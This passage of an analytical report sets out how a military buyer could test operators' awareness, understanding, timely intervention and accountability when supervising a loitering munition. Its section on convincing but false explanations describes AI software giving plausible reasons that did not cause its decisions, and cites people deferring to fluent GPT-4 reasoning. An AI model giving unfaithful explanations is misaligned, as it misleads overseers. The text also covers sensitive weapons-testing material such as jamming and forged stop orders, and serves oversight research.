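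Reviewers disagree about how disruptive the pauses are. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that none of the 11 studies in Endsley's review that tested whether freezing affects performance found an effect, but other reviewers consider the method intrusive. The main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the screens on. The operator is told that a question is waiting, accepts it when there is time, and can look up the answer. Testers time the response. SPAM detected expected differences in only 64 per cent of studies, and in 6 of 15 studies it harmed performance or added to the workload. Operators can also put off a question until a quiet moment, so the method partly misses the busy moments when awareness is most likely to fail.

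Neither method suits a full live trial, because testers cannot pause a munition in a dive, and extra questions make the mission less realistic. Green and colleagues suggest adding an exercise of less than a day to the trial, in which a few of the operators carry out a simpler mission that testers can pause. For the munition, this might be a simulated flight over the same range.

Testers can collect other evidence without interrupting the operator. They can time how long the operator takes to react to an important event, such as a bus entering the square. A trained observer can rate the operator's awareness, but sees only behaviour and has to guess what the operator knows. Eye-tracking equipment can record whether the operator looked at the bus, but not whether the operator understood what it meant.

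The most promising idea for the munition uses reports that soldiers make anyway. Before a mission, commanders list the facts they most need to know, which the US military calls essential elements of information. The commander of a trial could order operators to report every civilian vehicle that enters the square. Testers would then drive 50 such vehicles into it at recorded times and measure how many the operators reported, how accurately and how quickly. Green and colleagues caution that nobody has yet validated this measure.

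Operational testers currently rely mostly on questionnaires in which operators rate their own awareness. These are inexpensive and don't interrupt the operator's work, but an operator who missed an ambulance doesn't know they missed it, so their rating won't reflect the error. Operators also tend to rate their awareness more highly when the mission went well. A contract requirement that "90 per cent of operators report good situational awareness" would therefore measure operators' confidence rather than their awareness.

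The buyer could decide pass or fail on the simulator result and use the live trial to check whether that result holds. If operators report 45 of 50 vehicles in the simulator but 30 of 50 on the range, the simulator is probably too easy, and the supplier's pass is weaker evidence of operator awareness than it seemed.

### Explanations for operators, engineers and lawyers

An operator could answer every question about the scene and still not know why the munition selected a particular vehicle. Calls for "explainability", such as Allenhöfer's, are meant to address this, but the word covers two different products, and a contract should specify which.

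During an attack, the operator needs a short explanation that helps them decide whether to let the munition continue. At four words a second, a 40-word explanation takes 10 of the 15 seconds that the operator has for each munition in a minute, and the munition flies 300 m while the operator reads. A more useful screen might outline the vehicle, label it "tank", list the features the software relied on and add "poor visibility".

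Engineers and lawyers have days or weeks to study a system. They need a file that records where the training images came from, how error rates change with weather and type of target, which software version the testers used and which failures are already known. An operator can't open a 300-page file during a dive and has to rely on labels on a screen, which aren't enough for a lawyer conducting an Article 36 review. An inspector can check the file against a list of required contents, but somebody has to test the screen's explanations on operators to find out whether they work.

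### Can operators predict what the weapon will do?

If operators understand a weapon, they should be able to predict what it will do in situations they haven't seen before. This fits the definition of human agency in the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of recommended practices that 49 specialists helped to write. Under that definition, human agency is the ability to "understand and reasonably foresee a system's functions and effects" in the relevant context, decide in good time, and act on the decision.

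To test whether operators can predict what the munition will do, the buyer could record simulated flights and stop each recording just before the munition attacks, keeps searching or abandons the target. Operators would predict which it will do, then watch the outcome. The scenes should be new to them and include unusual ones, such as a burnt-out tank, a tractor under camouflage netting, or an armoured vehicle carrying wounded soldiers under a red cross. The munition should attack in about half the scenes. If it attacked in 90 per cent, an operator could score 90 per cent by always answering "attack", without understanding the munition.

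Scenes in which the munition makes a mistake reveal the most about an operator's understanding. An operator can predict correct behaviour just by knowing what the munition is supposed to do, but predicting that it will mistake a tractor for a tank requires some knowledge of how it actually works. A munition that errs in one scene in a hundred would produce only about one error in a 100-scene test, so testers would have to collect errors deliberately and score the operator's predictions of them separately.

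The buyer could train one group of operators with the explanations switched on and another with them switched off, then compare their predictions. If both groups predict equally well, the explanations have not improved the operators' understanding, even if the operators like them.

### Do explanations help operators reject the right attacks?

Prediction is only useful if it leads to better decisions. People advised by a machine can rely on it more than its reliability justifies (automation bias) or reject its advice even when it is better than their own judgment (algorithm aversion). An explanation that reduces one of these tendencies can increase the other, so testers have to measure both.

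Researchers increasingly use two measures of how people rely on AI advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, defines both for cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. "Relative positive AI reliance" is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is correct, and "relative positive self-reliance" is how often they keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses both to compare ways of explaining cyberattack warnings to drone operators, and treats a fall in self-reliance as a possible sign of over-reliance.

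A single accuracy score would mislead the buyer. Suppose operators and the munition disagree about 1,000 vehicles, and the munition is right about 900 of them.

| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Operators accept the munition's view when it is right | 450 of 900 (50%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| Operators keep their own view when the munition is wrong | 70 of 100 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
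| Correct final decisions | 520 of 1,000 | 770 of 1,000 |
| Munition's errors that operators let through | 30 | 50 |

The persuasive explanations raise overall accuracy by almost half but also let 20 more errors through. If those errors are attacks on civilian vehicles, many buyers would reject the trade-off. A contract could set a separate minimum for each measure. For instance, it could require operators to keep their own correct judgement at least 90 per cent of the time when the munition's output is wrong, and to accept the munition's correct output at least 70 per cent of the time when their own judgement was wrong.

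These measures require people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but the munition's operator would normally see the vehicle with the label "tank" already attached and might never form an independent view. Part of the test should therefore use the screen exactly as soldiers will see it, with wrong labels planted among the right ones. Testers should count how many mistaken attacks the operators stop and how many correct ones they call off.

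### Convincing explanations that are false

An explanation can satisfy operators and still have little to do with the cause of the weapon's behaviour. Suppose the supplier photographed most of its tanks on muddy training grounds and most of its lorries on roads. The software may have learned to identify large vehicles surrounded by mud as tanks. If a separate program has learned to write explanations that people find sensible, it may report "turret and tracks detected" because that is how people describe tanks. The operator would have no reason to doubt the explanation until the munition attacked a lorry in a muddy field.

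An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the decision, and operators are poorly placed to notice when it doesn't. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, rather than judging each explanation on its content. It also describes a study of brain scans in which detailed, fluent reasons from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, led people to defer to it even when its recommendation was wrong. Asking users whether they find an explanation clear or helpful can't establish whether it is faithful.

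Engineers can check an explanation by changing the input. If the control station lists the turret as the reason for classifying an object as a tank, they cover the turret in the image and run the software again. If the software's confidence stays the same, the turret may not have mattered. They then restore the turret and replace the mud in the background with a road. If the software now classifies the tank as a lorry, the background affected the result and the explanation left it out. The contract could require that, in at least 90 per cent of trials, hiding a feature named in the explanation reduces the software's confidence more than hiding an unnamed area of the same size.

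A tank with a grey square over its turret looks unlike the images the software was trained on, so the software may be reacting to the square rather than to the missing turret. Testers can reduce this problem by making physical changes on the range, such as using a dummy tank without a turret or parking a lorry in churned mud. The software may also have used both the turret and the tracks, in which case hiding one changes little because the other is enough. Testers can reduce this second problem by hiding features together as well as separately.

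A faithful explanation can still be useless. For example, an accurate list of the 4,000 image measurements that produced the label "tank" would pass the test above but would not help an operator. The buyer therefore needs both that test and the tests with people.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* favours steps that make users check for themselves, such as asking them why the recommendation might be wrong. For the munition, the station could require the operator to mark the turret on the image before approving a target. That would probably catch some errors, but it would use part of the operator's 15 seconds.

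### What experiments have found

Recent experiments with soldiers and cadets give only limited support to a common assumption among legal and ethical critics of military AI, that operators will simply approve whatever the machine proposes.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then got advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

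In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. But the advice was correct in many of those trials. In trials with wrong advice, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, attitudes to AI and skill in the practice rounds. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

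Kahn and colleagues also classify about 45 per cent of trials in both groups as rejections of correct advice, which probably exaggerates how much people distrusted the AI. The cadets' 516 trials are close to the number of easier rounds in which they should have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change.

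The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told testing was still under way. The public showed almost no difference. This suggests that trained people can use honest information about reliability, which is a reason to make the supplier provide it. The study can't establish that West Point's training caused the cadets' better results, because the groups differed in other ways and answered three years apart.

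A more serious limitation for the munition, acknowledged in the paper, is that the study covers only people who act on wrong advice, not people who fail to act when a machine gives them no warning. An operator-supervised weapon attacks if the operator does nothing, so inaction is the more dangerous error.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an earlier and much larger experiment that used the same task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure reliance, not error. Still, they raise the possibility that a short introductory course could make operators trust a weapon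 too much, so the army should test operators after the course it actually plans to give.

Soldiers may also trust AI too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) covers two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel worked with a replica of a real AI system for recommending targets, according to its abstract, reprinted in Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), by Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The team found no automation bias, and this gap disappeared when participants got more detailed information.

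That result is encouraging for supporters of explanations, but it concerns willingness to approve strikes. A higher approval rate is an improvement only if the additional strikes are justified. A buyer would still need the pair of measures described above to find out whether the detail helped soldiers tell good recommendations from bad ones.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI labels on people and objects affected participants' decisions to shoot in simulated battle scenes. The labels had no significant effect, for better or worse, in fairly simple scenes where participants trusted their own eyes. The munition's operator will often have to depend more on the labels, because someone who can't make out a red cross from 1 km away has little else to go on.

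Study results seem to depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. However, in a study published by the National Intelligence University (2023), a US government institution, experienced professionals engaged with the AI only grudgingly, even though they were more accurate when it explained its recommendations better.

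None of these experiments had people supervise several armed drones for hours. They give the army good reason to test its own operators on its own screen, and they don't support putting a general allowance for automation bias into the contract.

### When the display passes and the crew fails

Suppose the control station meets every criterion. Two years later, in the middle of a war, the army cuts the five-day course to one day and puts each operator in charge of six munitions. An operator misses a warning that the station displayed correctly, and a munition hits a bus. The supplier will point to the test results. The army may answer that everyone knows wartime crews are tired and badly trained, so a screen that works only for rested operators who took the full course was never fit for wartime use.

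Past accidents support both sides. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003 the Patriot air-defence system was involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to faults in its automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. A contract for a better machine might have prevented the faults, but the army was responsible for changing the practice.

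Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the risks of military AI come more from how people use it, and sometimes over-rely on it, than from the technology itself. On that view, most of the remedy lies with the armed forces. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) examines accidents with Tesla cars, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and army and navy air defences, and recommends a broader remedy that includes changes to training, design and organisational procedures.

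Sharing responsibility may also make each party less careful. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a worry that soldiers will take less care to prevent failures if they can blame a machine for them. Suppliers might also take less care if they can always blame the crew.

The contract can settle some of this in advance by treating the crew as part of the operating conditions, like wind and visibility. It would state the training course, number of munitions per operator and shift length for which the supplier guarantees the results. If crews within those limits can't follow what the munitions are doing, the supplier has to fix the station, but an army that exceeds the limits takes on the risk. The station could also enforce the training requirement by blocking launches by anyone without a current qualification. Armies at war would want a way to override this lock, and someone would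 have to answer for using it.

The army could also test outside the limits by repeating the simulator test with 30 operators who have had only one day of training. It could require the supplier to support this test without setting a pass mark. If 28 operators pass after five days of training and only 15 after one, a commander who sends one-day operators into combat will know that about half of them would have failed the test.

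## Can the operator's ability to intervene be tested?

An operator who sees on the screen that a munition is about to hit an ambulance still has to stop the attack in time. Intervention means any act by which an operator stops, redirects or deactivates a weapon after launch. For this to happen, the munition must first select a target and transmit the selection to the control station, which must display it. The operator must then notice the report, judge the target and press a control. Finally, the order must reach the munition by radio, and the munition must carry it out.

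Engineers can time the machine's steps with synchronised clocks and a camera pointed at the screen, and should get much the same result every time. They need real operators to time how long a person takes to notice, judge and act, and those results vary much more.

### Where 30 seconds go

Suppose the loitering munition reports a vehicle 1,200 m away and dives at it at 40 m/s. It will hit in 30 seconds.

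| Step | Time | How testers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The report reaches the control station | 1 s | Synchronised clocks on the munition and the station |
| The station displays it | 2 s | A camera filming the screen |
| The operator notices, judges and presses stop | Up to 22 s | Trained operators, with some wrong targets among the right ones |
| The order reaches the munition, which starts to turn | 2 s | Radio records and the test range's trackers |
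| The munition is too close to turn away | 3 s | Flights with dummy warheads and progressively later orders |

The last two rows mean the operator must press stop at least 5 seconds before impact. In the final 3 seconds the munition covers 120 m, and a 30-degree bank would move it only about 25 m sideways. The 2 seconds allowed for the order are the army's objective. If the supplier meets only the threshold of 5 seconds for the order, the operator's time falls from 22 seconds to 19.

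If four munitions report at once, the operator has an average of 5.5 seconds for each. Hepworth and colleagues write that the ability to intervene is meaningful only if the operator has enough time to understand the information and decide.

Bad weather can eliminate the operator's time to intervene. The machine's steps and the final approach take 8 seconds in total, during which the munition flies 320 m. If fog prevents the munition from recognising a vehicle until the vehicle is 320 m away, the operator has no time left, even though every part of the system is working as specified.

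The operator may also lack the necessary information for most of the 22 seconds. With the camera in the Red Cross example, a red cross 1 m wide is about twelve pixels wide at 300 m. If the video, like the report, takes 3 seconds to appear, the operator sees that image when the munition is 180 m from the ambulance and 4.5 seconds from impact, which is half a second too late to stop the attack. A camera with a 5-degree field of view would show the same detail at 1,200 m, so the choice of lens could determine whether the operator can stop the attack in time.

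### Requirements for delay and stopping

A criterion for the machine's part might read as follows, with invented figures:

> The munition shall not begin an attack unless the operator will have at least 20 seconds between the display of the target and the last moment when a stop order can take effect. If the operator presses the stop control before that moment, the munition shall disarm its warhead and pass at least 20 m from the target. Each limit shall hold in at least 99 per cent of attacks made with the weakest radio signal at which the control station permits an attack. The supplier shall demonstrate this for each limit, with 90 per cent confidence, in flights with dummy warheads.

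The first sentence bars the munition from attacking until the operator has had the required time to intervene. At 40 m/s, the munition would have to report a target from at least 1,120 m away. If it recognised a tank only at 600 m, it would have to fly off and approach again while the operator studied the image. Fog would therefore prevent some attacks, but the operator would still have the chance to stop any that went ahead.

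Testers should give many of their stop orders just before the cut-off, because even a system with a slow radio or computer could respond in time to an order given at the start of the dive. They should also send forged orders and recordings of old ones. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a system can detect an enemy's attempt to take control. An enemy who could forge a stop order could protect every tank in the square. The 2 seconds must include the time taken to check that an order is genuine.

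The operators need a separate criterion:

> Each operator shall supervise four munitions in simulated missions in which all four report targets within 5 seconds of one another. Operators shall stop at least 95 per cent of attacks on vehicles other than armoured vehicles, and no more than 10 per cent of attacks on armoured vehicles.

Without the second limit, an operator could pass by stopping everything. The army would also have to specify the operators' training and other duties, as in the awareness test.

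### How many munitions one operator can supervise

Stumborg and colleagues ask whether there are enough operators for the systems that need them. By a simple estimate based only on attention time, one operator could supervise six munitions if each needs 10 seconds of attention and can then fly unattended for 50 seconds.

That estimate leaves out the time machines spend waiting for an operator who is busy or hasn't noticed them. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) found that including these waits reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. The number fell by 36 per cent even when the drones acted by themselves unless the operator objected. If a supplier promises that one operator can control twelve munitions, the real number could therefore be eight or even four.

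Average workload also understates the busiest moments. If four munitions together send an average of one report a minute at random times, about 31 per cent of reports will be followed by another within 22 seconds (1 − e^(−22/60)). Armoured vehicles usually travel in groups, so real reports would bunch more than this.

Operators may also rely more on a system's advice when they are hurried. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 participants estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with advice from an AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, their average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, while their confidence barely changed. Estimating tumour cells is very different from stopping an attack, but the result is a reason to test operators at the busiest pace the army expects.

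The buyer could repeat the simulator test with two, four and six munitions, set the highest number that passes as the contract limit, and require the control station to block launches beyond it. The station could also handle munitions one at a time, so that each report gets its full 22 seconds. The fourth munition would then wait 66 seconds, in which a tank moving at 10 m/s travels 660 m, so some targets would escape.

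### Approval and veto

The munition described so far has a veto design, which engineers call management by exception. It attacks unless the operator objects. In an approval design, it would attack only if the operator agreed. Suppose an operator needs 8 seconds to judge each target and four reports arrive together.

| What happens | Approval design | Veto design |
|---|---|---|
| The operator judges two targets before time runs out | The other two munitions don't attack | The other two attack without review |
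| The operator is looking elsewhere | No attack | The attack goes ahead |
| The radio loses the operator's order | No attack | The attack goes ahead |
| The operator accepts every report without thinking | Wrong attacks go ahead | Wrong attacks go ahead |

The approval design is safer in the first three cases, but it lets more tanks escape. For a gun that defends a ship against missiles, waiting for approval could mean losing the ship. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a mission requires action faster than people can effectively intervene. The munition's mission usually doesn't, because the munition can circle while the operator decides.

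In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) tested operators who each supervised four simulated drones. The design in which the automation acted unless the operator vetoed it performed best on several measures, but operators who used it destroyed friendly targets more often. A buyer who scored only speed and enemy losses would have chosen that design.

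A buyer can fairly easily test whether a munition that needs an operator's approval waits for it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that a robot's approval gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and that every such request went ahead once the researchers removed the gate. But a random number generator supplied the approvals, and the paper leaves human judgment to a future study. The gate would have passed with nobody paying attention, so the buyer also has to plant wrong targets and count how many the operators approve.

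Stumborg and colleagues also raise the possibility of a mixed design, in which the operator sets a minimum confidence level above which the system may act without approval. This would save time on clear images of tanks. It would also allow the system to act on the software's highest-confidence errors without approval, so testers would need to include those errors deliberately.

### When the link fails

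A stop order is useless if the munition can't receive it. Nine of the questions in the study by Stumborg and colleagues cover what a system can do after its operator loses control, such as continue its last task, loiter, return to base, call for instructions over an emergency channel or destroy itself. Others cover whether it can be barred from attacking targets that no operator has selected, or from making any targeting decision.

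A munition might be capable of all of these, so the contract has to specify which one it uses and when.

| Behaviour | Main drawback | Test under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A cheap jammer can send every munition home | Jam the radio and satellite navigation during the search; check the route and that the munition attacks nothing on the way |
| Loiter | The battery runs down while the munition circles | Keep jamming until the battery is low; check that the fallback starts |
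| Abort the attack | A brief dropout can save a tank | Start jamming at different points in the dive; measure how closely the munition passes the target |
| Continue the attack | Nobody can stop a mistaken attack | Start jamming just after the operator approves a target; check that the munition attacks only that vehicle |

Continuing an attack after the radio link is lost is easier to defend when an operator has already approved the vehicle, since the munition then behaves much like an ordinary homing missile. It would be dangerous in a veto design, because the enemy could turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one by jamming the radio. The army might have the munition abort any dive at a vehicle that nobody has approved, and otherwise circle for two minutes and return.

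The munition also needs to detect when the link has failed. The control station could send it a coded signal several times a second, and the munition would treat the link as lost if the signals stopped for a set time. If this timeout were 10 seconds and jamming began 12 seconds before impact, the munition would detect the loss with 2 seconds left, too late to turn away. With a 2-second timeout, it could still turn away if jamming began at least 5 seconds before impact, the same cut-off as the operator's.

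A short limit has a drawback too, because it can make the munition abandon attacks needlessly. If hills and ordinary interference interrupt the radio for more than 2 seconds about once every five minutes, this would happen in about one attack in twelve.

Testers should jam each direction of the radio link separately. A jammer disrupts receivers, and one parked beside the tanks is much closer to the munition's receiver than to the control station's. The operator might therefore still see clear video from a munition that can no longer receive orders. To avoid misleading the operator, the station could show the link as working only while the munition confirms that it is receiving signals. Stumborg and colleagues also ask whether operators can verify that they have regained control after a failure. To test this, a tester could restore the radio link, send an order and compare the station's display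 with what the munition does.

### Does a working stop button amount to control?

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US statement to the UN expert group that an operator who reflexively approves a weapon's recommendations "would be exercising little, if any, judgment". Stumborg and colleagues raise the same worry when they ask about people "mindlessly" pressing a fire button. The argument applies equally to an operator who could press stop but never has good reason to doubt the machine.

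*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a score for meaningful human control that combines five measures. The ability to override the weapon counts for 30 per cent. It scores 0 if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if the abort channel may be unavailable, and 1 if an operator can always abort. The munition would get 0.5, because an enemy can jam its radio. Time to intervene counts for only 10 per cent, so a weapon that left its operator no time at all could still score 90 per cent overall. The paper calls its weights illustrative, but the larger problem is adding the measures together, because a stop button is useless without time to press it. Setting a separate pass mark for each measure would avoid this problem.

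### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the two fatal Patriot accidents of 2003, US batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew's radar showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system's electronic request for identification got no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence.

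The crew had about a minute to decide, nearly three times as long as the munition's operator. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The inquiry found several other causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were based on many types from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working on its own, without full contact with its headquarters.

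*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Two Patriot missiles hit the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18C, on 2 April, according to The Register (2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

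The board judged Patriot's defence against real missiles a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine that threatened its assigned areas, and none caused damage or loss of life. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements were against friendly aircraft, which matches two out of eleven, and called the rate unacceptable.

During the 30 days the board examined, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software had misread one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong about four times in five. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. It recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays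 and training.

An Army briefing in 2003 went further and advised crews to operate Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Patriot already had both semi-automatic and automatic modes, according to an account published by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. But changing modes alone would not have given the crew that fired on the Tornado a better air picture or taught them to doubt the symbol on their screen.

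A test of Patriot's controls would probably not have revealed these problems. Testers would have learned more by flying friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment, mixed in with thousands of other harmless flights, towards a battery without its main radios and counting how often the crew fired. The munition's buyer should likewise test operators on degraded equipment and make real targets as rare in the test as they may be in war.

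### Measuring how much the operator's choice matters

If operators always follow the machine, they have little influence on what it attacks. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure that influence. For a weapon that classifies targets while an operator makes the final choice, the formula is:

> Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

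Here X is the operator's choice to attack or not, and Y is the machine's classification. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A choice that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that never varies has an entropy of 0. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the operator's choice once the machine's classification is known. The operator's share of responsibility is 0 if the classification always predicts the choice, and 100 per cent if it doesn't help to predict the choice at all. The model measures causal influence, and a court might divide blame quite differently.

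Suppose the munition labels half the vehicles it finds as tanks and half as something else, and the operator can overrule either label. The operator follows each label equally often, so H(X) is 1 bit. If that rate is 90 per cent, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits.

| How often the operator follows the label | Remaining uncertainty | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
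| 100% | 0 bits | 0% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 100% |

The operator in the last row could be deciding by coin toss. An operator who overrules one label in ten at random gets the same 47 per cent as one who overrules only the munition's mistakes. The model therefore measures influence, which is necessary for control, but not whether the operator uses it well.

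Douer and Meyer apply the model to a simplified autonomous weapon, assuming a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is. They find that the operator's share drops below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from everything else. The share rises if the operator and the machine's designers weigh mistakes very differently, for instance if the operator is far more worried about hitting civilians than the designers were.

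Their model gives approval and veto designs the same score because the operator has the same information and the final decision in both. That reasoning only holds if time doesn't matter. The model doesn't include time, so it scores an operator with 22 seconds the same as one with 2.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students. The students played factory inspectors who had to judge from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed how a machine had classified it. Of the two machines, the weaker classified 69 per cent of items correctly and the stronger 87 per cent. The researchers made the task harder for half the students by making good and defective items look more alike.

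| Student's task | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Harder | Stronger | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | Stronger | 47% | 60% |

The model's predictions were fairly close except for students with the harder task and the stronger machine. Those students had nearly four times as much influence as predicted, and it made their results worse than if they had followed the light.

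This result makes a minimum share a poor contract requirement. A supplier could raise the operator's share by making the munition worse at recognising tanks, or by encouraging operators to overrule it more often. The experiment was also far removed from combat, since students judged rectangles that stayed on the screen for 30 seconds. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which further demonstrates the model, calls itself an initial step towards applying it to real life.

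The formula requires many decisions made under stable conditions, so it can't be calculated for a single attack, and learning and fatigue can distort it. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two other measures for single attacks. One compares how much the operator's own information and the machine's information contributed to the operator's assessment of the situation. The other rates how reasonable the operator's action was, given everything the operator knew. Investigators would have to estimate what the operator believed and how the operator valued each possible outcome, which may be very hard after a fatal mistake.

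The original formula is most useful to a buyer as a warning. If operators in the simulator have a share close to zero, the army should find out whether that is because the munition is nearly always right or because the operators have no independent way to check it. Douer and Meyer argue that people contribute significantly only when they add something the machine lacks, such as their own source of information. The army could give half the operators live video from a separate reconnaissance drone, then check whether that half stops more of the wrong attacks without stopping more of the right ones.

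## Can the records show who decided what?

After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the first public account was wrong. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the ship's Aegis system had tracked an aircraft at 7,500 feet, flying at 520 mph and descending towards the ship. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Aegis's data reportedly showed the aircraft at about 12,000 feet, flying at 400 mph and climbing. The Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says* noted that some critics had suspected a malfunction. The recordings indicated instead that the crew had misread correct data.

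The loitering munition would need an operational log that records what the weapon sensed and did and what its operators saw and ordered. If the munition hit an ambulance, for example, the log would need to be able to settle the same kind of dispute.

| What the investigator needs | Question it helps to answer | Where a copy can survive the munition |
|---|---|---|
| The commander's order, with its limits as the munition stored them | Did anyone authorise this attack? | Control station, before launch |
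| Versions of the software and trained model | Which product was flying? | Control station, before launch |
| Camera images and other sensor data | What could the munition detect? | Only what it transmits |
| Target classification and confidence | What did the software take the ambulance for? | Only what it transmits |
| A recording of the operator's screen | What could the operator see, and when? | Control station |
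| Orders sent and received | Did the operator try to stop the attack, and did the order arrive? | Control station, but only the munition can confirm receipt |

All of these records need synchronised times. The operator has to press stop at least 5 seconds before impact. If the logs show the order 6 seconds before impact and the munition didn't turn away, the supplier has to explain why. But if the station's clock and the munition's clock differ by 2 seconds, the order may have come only 4 seconds before impact, which is too late. The contract could require the clocks to agree within 0.1 seconds, and the station could keep measuring the difference through the coded signals it already sends to check the link.

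In a veto design, the decision to let an attack go ahead is especially hard to record. The operator makes it by doing nothing, so the log contains no order. A screen recording can prove that the station displayed the ambulance for 22 seconds, but not that the operator looked at it. The station could ask the operator to press a "seen" button, but this would take up some of the time available to veto the attack, and operators could soon start pressing it by reflex.

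### Development logs and operational logs

Stumborg and colleagues divide their questions about records into two groups. The 53 questions on development cover where the training data, algorithms and computer hardware came from, and who handled or changed them. Some concern shortcuts, such as the buyer waiving safety or testing rules. Others cover whether the approval documents list conditions of use that would cancel the approval.

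The second group has 49 questions on operations. They cover the commands the system receives, the identities of the accountable operator and commander, the algorithm versions in use, lost signals, and the system's position relative to permitted and forbidden areas. They also cover storage, retention and access. None covers recording the operator's screen, so a buyer of the munition should add that.

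US policy emphasizes development more. The "traceable" principle in the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* covers methods, data sources and design documentation. Directive 3000.09 requires "technologies and data sources" that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre identifies this wording as new in 2023. A supplier could plausibly satisfy both with a thorough development file and no record of any attack.

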